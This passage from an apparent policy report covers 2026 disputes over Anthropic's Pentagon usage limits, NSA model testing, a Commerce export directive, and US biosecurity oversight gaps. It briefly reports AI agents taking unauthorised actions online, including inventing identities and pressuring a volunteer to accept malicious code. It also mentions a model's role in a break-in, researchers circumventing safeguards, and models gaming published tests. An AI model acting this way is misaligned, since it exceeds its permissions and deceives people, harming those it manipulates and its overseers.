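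The D.C. Circuit nonetheless upheld the other designation a month later. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The 2018 act covers anyone who may "manipulate" a system, and the majority held that the word implies no bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds too restrictive.

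The different wording of the two statutes explains only part of the disagreement between the courts, because the D.C. Circuit also found that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution. Neither court has to follow the other. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the law describe a different kind of threat.

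On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

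The courts have ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, but not on whether AI mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons would be lawful. The Pentagon does not have to accept a vendor's limits. Judge Lin took it as undisputed that the Pentagon can choose its own supplier, and her order does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

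### Should a vendor be able to refuse a lawful use?

The case for letting the Pentagon set the limits starts with democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut funding, but the public doesn't elect Anthropic's directors. If each supplier set its own rules, an officer would also have to know which model a tool used to know what the tool was allowed to do. Someone must also interpret terms like "mass surveillance", and if the company does so, it can end up judging particular operations.

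According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it would be a poor way to run a war. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies, and in February Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

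The government also argued that trust in the supplier matters more with AI than with other equipment. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* that government lawyers at a July hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. Tests can indeed miss a hidden flaw, but this is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's were no riskier than the rest.

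Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" permits a great deal. American agencies can buy commercial data about people's movements and habits without a warrant. Until recently, they lacked the staff to turn millions of these records into individual profiles, but a language model could do that work without any change in the law. No American statute imposes a general ban on fully autonomous weapons. The main limits are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can change, so a company that agrees to "all lawful uses" also agrees to any use that becomes lawful later.

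Amodei's objection to letting Claude choose targets is stronger than his objection to mass surveillance. The developer of a model knows a lot about how it fails, so a warning that it is not ready to choose targets is technical advice that a sensible customer would want. Anthropic objects to mass surveillance mostly because Claude would do it well. That is a political judgement, and Anthropic has no special standing to make it for the country. But a company doesn't need such standing to decline to sell something, and the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

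Competition also limits what one vendor's terms can achieve. In their February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". After employee protests in 2018, Google chose not to renew its work on Project Maven, an early Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI, and the project continued with other companies.

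Refusing can also be expensive. Anthropic told the court that reinstating the government's measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. A smaller developer that saw this might well accept whatever terms the Pentagon offered.

Contract terms cannot replace law. They bind one customer's use of one company's model, the company usually can't detect a breach, and the customer can go elsewhere. Anthropic's terms did force a public argument about two uses that the government would otherwise have decided on in private.

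Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not take the same form in Europe. A European ministry could still reject a supplier's limits and buy from someone else, and the AI Act would not prevent it.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Because of the phase-out period, the military could still be using it. Only the military and its contractors hold the records needed to answer many of the questions people have about AI in that war.

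The US military confirmed that it had used "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. One tool was the Maven system, which Palantir now supplies and which succeeded the project that Google left. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported in November that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

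That is about one target every 86 seconds. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, since many people can work at once and planners may have prepared the list well before the war. But it does make "a human decides" less informative than it first appears, because an officer who spends an hour checking a target and one who clicks through a list have both made the final decision.

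One of the American strikes hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. Press reports citing US officials have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

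Claude's part in this is even less certain. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Amodei, when asked about Minab in June, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. His answer is consistent with the court record, which indicates that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. He also had an obvious interest in distancing his company from the strike.

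To show that the model contributed to the deaths, an investigator would have to establish several things:

- that Claude handled information about this particular target
- that it got something wrong which it could have got right from the data it had
- that the people who approved the strike relied on the error

If the military's records still listed the school as a military site, a model that repeated them accurately would have worked as designed, and the main failure would lie with whoever should have updated the records. If newer information was available and the model left it out of a summary, the model would have contributed to the failure, and it could make the same kind of error when a hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without the prompts, outputs and approval logs.

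Those records may be harder to get now than in the spring. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch. Crowell & Moring reports that contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the government considers privileged. If a committee asked Palantir for its correspondence with the Pentagon about Minab, the Pentagon could therefore claim privilege and tell the company not to hand it over.

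Anthropic's two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans, probably would not have prevented the bombing of the school in Iran, even if the Pentagon had accepted and followed them. The strike did not involve surveillance of Americans, and it was not lethal autonomous warfare if an officer approved the target, as the military's general account implies.

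## What happens when security agencies act on models sold to the public?

National security agencies can also act on models sold to the public, without most of the procedures a civilian regulator must follow. The US government took two such steps in June 2026. An executive order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect military networks, the job of deciding which new models are unusually good at hacking. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export control law to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic then withdrew both models from all customers, including Americans.

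The background to both steps was Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld it in April because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, and other developers soon had similar models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test these models.

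### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, three days before NSPM-11. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define further.

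The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The wording doesn't make clear whether "such a determination" means the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. Journalists generally take it to mean the designation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note, stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

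Developers take part through a voluntary framework, which the same officials had to design with them. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is to let the organisations that run power grids, banks and hospitals fix their systems before attackers get equally good tools.

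Under the order, the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, though press reports often describe it as a wait before public release. If a developer handed over a model on 1 March and the government took the full 30 days, partners could have it on 31 March. The public would get it after the partners' head start, and the order sets no limit on how long that lasts.

The order also rules out a licensing scheme, though in narrow terms. Its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, but a later clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers. These include export control, so the directive that followed ten days later did not breach the order's wording.

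Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out when the order appeared that a developer who declines to join the programme still cannot avoid the NSA's assessments. The order itself attaches few consequences to the label. But other agencies learn from the label which models the NSA worries about, and some of those agencies have stronger powers.

### The export directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

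Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to export or transfer either model. Access by any foreign national counted as an export, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

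The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad does not identify foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French exchange student in Chicago. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available. Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 for a time, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

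Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts", but argued that the directive had not followed such a process. It warned that if every developer had to withdraw a model over a narrow weakness in its safeguards, new releases would more or less stop.

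### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions that Lutnick's letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let the department notify a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick gave this risk as the reason.

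Lawyers call such notices "is-informed" letters. The Commerce Department sends them privately to one company at a time and has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore says the tool is not new, but calls this order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

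The legal basis looks weak, at least for ordinary customers. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software remotely was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. The letter also used a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

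The export regulations cover the "release" of technology to a foreign person. Fable 5 users receive answers to their requests, but never the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat this as a release, because under Commerce's own 2016 rule, potential access to a technology is not enough. The department's best reply is that rivals who collect enough of a model's answers can use them to train a copy. But the regulations don't count sharing a program's compiled code with a foreign person in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

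Commerce had a much stronger case when it required a licence for Anthropic's own foreign engineers, because anyone who handles the weights has the technology itself.

No court had ruled on these arguments when the directive ended. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the judge with little to decide.

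Members of Congress also asked, in a letter of 18 June, whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, answered part of the question at a House hearing in July. He testified that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

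### How access returned

Anthropic's customers got the models back in stages.

| Dates (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations that the government approved |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks under way about the other partners |

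On 26 June, a second letter partially restored access to Mythos 5 by exempting certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the licence requirement. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the export bureau's evaluation of the risks the models "now" presented (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

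Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new automated filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about weaknesses in its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear which of these steps, if any, Commerce had demanded.

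The government has also not published the evaluation behind the directive. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an assessment of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing body in the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that in its own tests, several less capable models could do everything that Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. If that is right, the directive did little to restrict access to these capabilities. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and outsiders can't check it against the government's evidence.

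Commerce also has not explained why it acted only against Anthropic, while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court. Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic. The Amazon report seems a sufficient explanation, but the secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

### The framework finished in August

The White House presented the finished voluntary framework on 4 August to developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It does not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so most of what the public knows comes from unnamed attendees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that companies had commented on a draft but were relying largely on memory for the final text.

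By these accounts, a covered frontier model must be closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, found no clear definition of either condition. During the review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the framework limits employees' access.

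The reviewers come from several parts of the administration. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the reviewers want models as close to launch-ready as possible. This probably excludes models that a company uses only internally, like Tarnholm's strongest version. OpenAI's unreleased research model, which took part in the Hugging Face break-in in July, might never have come up for review either.

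Nolan said the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but nobody has published a list of participants. Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He didn't say which companies had joined or whether any had handed over an unreleased model, and Defense One concluded that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully operating. Neither the NSA nor the White House appears to have named any covered frontier model, so outsiders can't tell how many models the threshold covers.

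The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. In September, the government reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, but the National Cyber Director's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

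### The case for using security powers

Speed is the most obvious advantage. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released the models. The EU's AI Office could not have compelled anything that month, because its enforcement powers did not start until August. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argues that conventional regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was completed, and prefers a flexible structure in which companies and officials exchange information.

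Security agencies also have information that civilian testers don't, much of it classified, about what foreign hackers can already do and which American systems they are trying to enter. This is useful for judging how much a model would help an attacker. The tests themselves are also worth keeping secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on published questions, and the questions might show attackers where the government thinks it is vulnerable.

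The framework could help even if it never stops a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says early access is likely to raise the chance of spotting dangerous capabilities before the public gets a model. It also warns that agencies holding sensitive details of many companies' models would be an attractive target for hackers.

The events of June support the argument about speed better than the one about knowledge. Government testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, along with private firms and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers. A report from another company's researchers prompted the directive. When Kessler had to say who assessed the risk, he named CAISI, not the NSA. Classified knowledge may have played a part, but there is no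 public evidence that it did.

The government could publish the review procedure, the number of designated models and a route of appeal without revealing any test questions, so even a good reason for secrecy would justify only some of what it has withheld. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected to the closed framework on similar grounds, posting that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work".

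### What the NSA's test leaves out

The NSA helps set the standard, decides which models meet it, and is also a customer. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency has been trying out a version of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that wants a model for breaking into foreign networks has mixed motives when it judges how dangerous the model is and who else should have it. The order requires consultation with other officials, which helps, but it gives none of them a veto.

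The classified benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model could give dangerous help with a biological weapon and still fall below the threshold. A model's skill at hacking also doesn't show whether it will hack without being told to. On the day of the White House meeting, the British AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI had switched off some safeguards and given the agents internet access, so these figures don't describe ordinary use, but they concern a risk that a capability score would miss.

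The framework also excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't recall such a model or add a filter to copies people already have, so testing before release matters more than it does for a closed model. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying there is "a huge overlap" between open models and Chinese ones. In the administration's defence, a Chinese developer was never likely to send its next model to the NSA, and officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and a public warning. But American open models, which Cairncross wants the whole world to adopt, still go untested.

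The public learns little from this testing. Axios found that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release. CAISI used to publish some of its findings, but *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), sent by the Republican senator in June, refers to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop. If the NSA finds a dangerous flaw in a commercial model, a hospital that uses the model may hear about it only if the developer chooses to tell its customers.

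### How voluntary is the programme?

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing in all but name, because every developer had just seen what could happen to Anthropic. The centre is a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump, but people on the right reached a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the programme as an involuntary preapproval regime, and Adam Thierer of the free-market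 R Street Institute calls it "de facto licensing".

The strongest evidence is the answer Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, gave when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's path. A company that hears this from him has good reason to treat an invitation as mandatory.

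Both cases, however, happened before the framework was finished. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers before its launch but still got the directive, so it is a poor example of a developer being punished for staying out. Nobody has yet shown that a developer declined the August programme and suffered for it. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step.

The difference between a request and a licence still matters, because a licensing law would give companies something to appeal against. A separate essay in Just Security about the order argues that the president could not have imposed mandatory licensing without a statute, and that the courts would have stopped an attempt. An informal request is much harder to challenge in court. OpenAI could hardly have sued over a restriction it had agreed to, and suing would have been even harder for its competitors and customers,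 who could not see the terms.

The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism. If officials help choose trusted partners in secret, they could give only one political party early access to a powerful model. That example is hypothetical, and a commercial version is more likely, since a bank that gets a model weeks before its rivals has an advantage, whatever the reason for choosing it.

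### Users and governments outside the United States

The June directive cut off foreigners because of their nationality, regardless of what they were doing. The AI Act treats the use of a model in a hospital very differently from its use for military intelligence, but Lutnick's letter required an American licence for both, and allied governments needed one too.

The harm from such a decision depends on where the model runs. If a European police force used a search tool that called Fable 5 over the internet, the tool stopped working that Friday evening unless it could switch to another model. A defence ministry with a copy of a model's weights on its own computers could have kept using it, though a directive might still have blocked updates. Mistral's promise to run its products on France's own infrastructure offers some protection against such decisions.

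Foreign partners also waited longest. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, ending the licence requirement, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over giving Mythos 5 to its international partners, so Washington apparently still had a say. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, so some allied access had returned quickly.

It is unclear whether allies are assured a place in the new programme. Axios could not establish whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply. Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. A head start for American organisations has some benefit for Europeans, because a flaw that an American bank finds in widely used software will usually be fixed for everyone. But those organisations will not be looking for flaws in software that only a Dutch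 water company uses.

American restrictions could also stop European supervisors from evaluating a model. The AI Office can now demand access to a model on the EU market, but its staff are foreign nationals under American law. If Commerce sent Anthropic another letter like the one in June while the Office was evaluating Fable 5, Anthropic would risk criminal penalties in the United States if it let the evaluation continue without a licence, and a fine in Europe if it stopped. It would almost certainly obey the American order and stop the evaluation, and the Commission might well decide not to punish it for that.

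Documents would be easier to obtain, because the June letter restricted the models and not documents about them. The AI Office could probably still have asked for Anthropic's risk assessment. A broader directive might also cover some documents, since American export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or produce a controlled item.

Classified test results could be a more lasting obstacle. The executive order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". If the NSA told a developer in confidence that its model could break into a certain kind of industrial control system, the developer would have to take that risk seriously under the AI Act. But it could not lawfully give the classified details to the AI Office, so its risk assessment would have to leave them out.

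## Where does oversight of dangerous biological research fall short?

Oversight of dangerous biological research has two main weaknesses. In the United States, most of the rules apply only to laboratories that take federal money, hold a pathogen that is on an official list, or order DNA under a policy that requires them to use a supplier that screens orders. When a government does the research in secret for its own defence, hardly anyone outside that government can check it.

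Dual-use research of concern is life-science research that has a legitimate purpose but produces results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. A study of how a virus spreads may help both vaccine designers and attackers, and the virus could also escape by accident.

| What sets off the US rule | What it requires | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | Review of risky experiments, and no funding for the riskiest | Laboratories without federal funding |
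| Possession of a listed agent | Registration, background checks and inspections | Anyone working with an unlisted agent |
| An order for synthetic DNA | Federally funded buyers must use suppliers that screen | Private buyers, and suppliers that serve only them |

A privately funded company could avoid the funding rules, the list of regulated pathogens and DNA screening by studying an unlisted virus and buying its DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen. Canadian virologists came fairly close to this when they rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. An American drug company paid for the work, which was meant to lead to a vaccine. The US funding rules did not apply, and horsepox was not on the US list. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that the risks of synthetic DNA are not hypothetical.

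### Rules that depend on federal funding

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern in March 2012, after two US-funded teams altered a bird flu virus so that it spread more easily among mammals. Federal agencies had to search the projects they funded for any that used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and might have one of seven worrying effects, such as making an agent more harmful. A second policy, in 2014, required institutions that took federal life-science money to run similar checks through their own committees. These checks covered all their work with the 15 agents, including privately funded work, but neither policy applied to companies that took no federal money.

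In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services added a stricter review for enhanced pathogens, which are those that researchers make more transmissible or deadly and that might then cause a pandemic. A panel from across the department reviewed such a project before the department would fund it, but only if the funding agency, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), referred it. By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects.

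The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in January 2023 that the department had not explained when a researcher could "reasonably" anticipate creating an enhanced pathogen. NIH staff therefore had wide discretion over which proposals to send to the panel. The panel may have reviewed so few because of how staff used that discretion, or because scientists rarely propose such experiments.

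The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the government, recommended broader oversight the same month. It wanted the stricter review to cover pathogens that were only moderately transmissible or deadly before the experiment, if the work might make them a pandemic threat. It also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance, and to replace the list of 15 agents with a policy covering any human, animal or plant pathogen. Finally, it urged the government to extend oversight beyond federally funded research, which the funding agencies could not do by themselves.

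The Biden administration adopted part of this in May 2024, when it merged the older policies into one. The new policy covered many more agents and put projects into two categories, one for dual-use research of concern and a stricter one for enhanced pathogens. Its coverage still depended on federal funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it.

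### The order of May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. Its text, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), accuses the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with "insufficient levels of oversight". Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The order told agencies to stop funding the dangerous kind and to suspend projects that might qualify until a new policy was ready. It set three deadlines, and the government missed at least the first two.

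| Task in the order | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the 2024 framework for screening DNA orders | 90 days (3 August 2025) | New policy on 5 November 2026 |
| Replace the 2024 research policy | 120 days (2 September 2025) | New policy on 20 July 2026 |
| Produce a strategy for research without federal funding | 180 days (1 November 2025) | In July 2026 a working group had yet to explore the options |

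The suspension therefore took the place of a policy for more than a year. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a June 2025 NIH notice on terminating or suspending dangerous research. Agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute.

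The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It drops the lists of agents and applies to research on any biological agent if the research could both have one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or helping it resist treatment, and seriously harm society. Federal agencies may not fund research that aims at such an outcome or has a substantial risk of reaching it. If the outcome is only possible, a new independent review body must first examine the research and make a recommendation.

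Scientists declare in writing whether their own proposals fall under the policy, an official at their institution certifies the declaration, and the funding agency checks it. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a proposal falls outside the policy. A laboratory can lose its federal funding for up to five years for a false declaration or for failing to report unexpected dangerous results.

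Both supporters and critics of tighter rules dislike the wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it will scare people away from infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead.

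Lipsitch's complaint stems from replacing lists with a test based on consequences. With a list, scientists know in advance whether a rule applies, but a list leaves out whatever its writers did not think of. The test can cover those cases, but two honest scientists can apply it to the same experiment and disagree. The policy makes agreement harder by having them weigh benefits for medicine against harms to society without explaining how.

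The policy covers any institution that receives federal life-science money. These institutions must report each year on dangerous or potentially dangerous research they do with non-federal money, which the policy doesn't directly forbid. Institutions without federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal grants or contracts. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, which would include training AI models on biological data, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part.

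NIH is separately revising its laboratory safety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (August 2026) would extend guidelines written for genetically modified material to all biohazards and strengthen each institution's safety committees. This should help prevent accidents in NIH-funded laboratories.

### Rules that depend on a list

The Select Agent rules apply regardless of who funds the research. They cover roughly 60 agents and toxins that the government considers severe threats to people, animals or plants. Anyone who wants to keep one must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, and possessing one without registering is a crime. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and inspectors visit the laboratory, which must keep the agent secure and account for it.

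Of the three American triggers, this one comes closest to ordinary regulation. Congress created it by statute, a president cannot simply replace it, and it covers companies, universities and the army's own laboratories. The July 2026 policy leaves it in place.

The weakness of these rules is that they cover only listed agents. Officials must review the list at least every two years, but a newly discovered virus is not covered until they add it, and an altered version of a harmless virus may never be added. The natural form of the virus that causes COVID-19 is not on the list, although officials added certain laboratory-made hybrids of it in 2021. Keeping the list short makes sense because registration is expensive and hospitals have to handle common germs quickly. But a list based mostly on agents' existing properties is poorly suited to overseeing experiments meant to change those properties.

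Registration doesn't guarantee safety either. In 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that an army facility in Utah had for years sent other laboratories live anthrax that its staff thought was dead. The facility was registered, and inspectors had visited. A private company in Maryland that received a sample noticed the mistake.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

Most laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to specification. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Companies began to develop such checks on their own after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. The US government first issued guidance in 2010, but only as a voluntary best practice (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

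*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) finds that by 2024 most large suppliers screened their orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently, so a customer refused by one company can try another. In April 2024, the government made screening a condition of federal research funding. The ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required funded laboratories to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that met its conditions. Executive Order 14292 then called for a replacement before the framework had fully taken effect.

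The November 2026 replacement is considerably stronger. Recipients of federal life-science money may buy only from certified suppliers, according to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must verify customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen all but very short sequences with software approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. NIST will also test whether suppliers can be fooled, instead of relying on their assurances as the government did before.

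Under a new US policy, new benchtop DNA synthesizers must refuse any job that approved software has not cleared. Gronvall points out that the many machines already in laboratories are exempt, as 王 reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a summary of coverage in *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require it.

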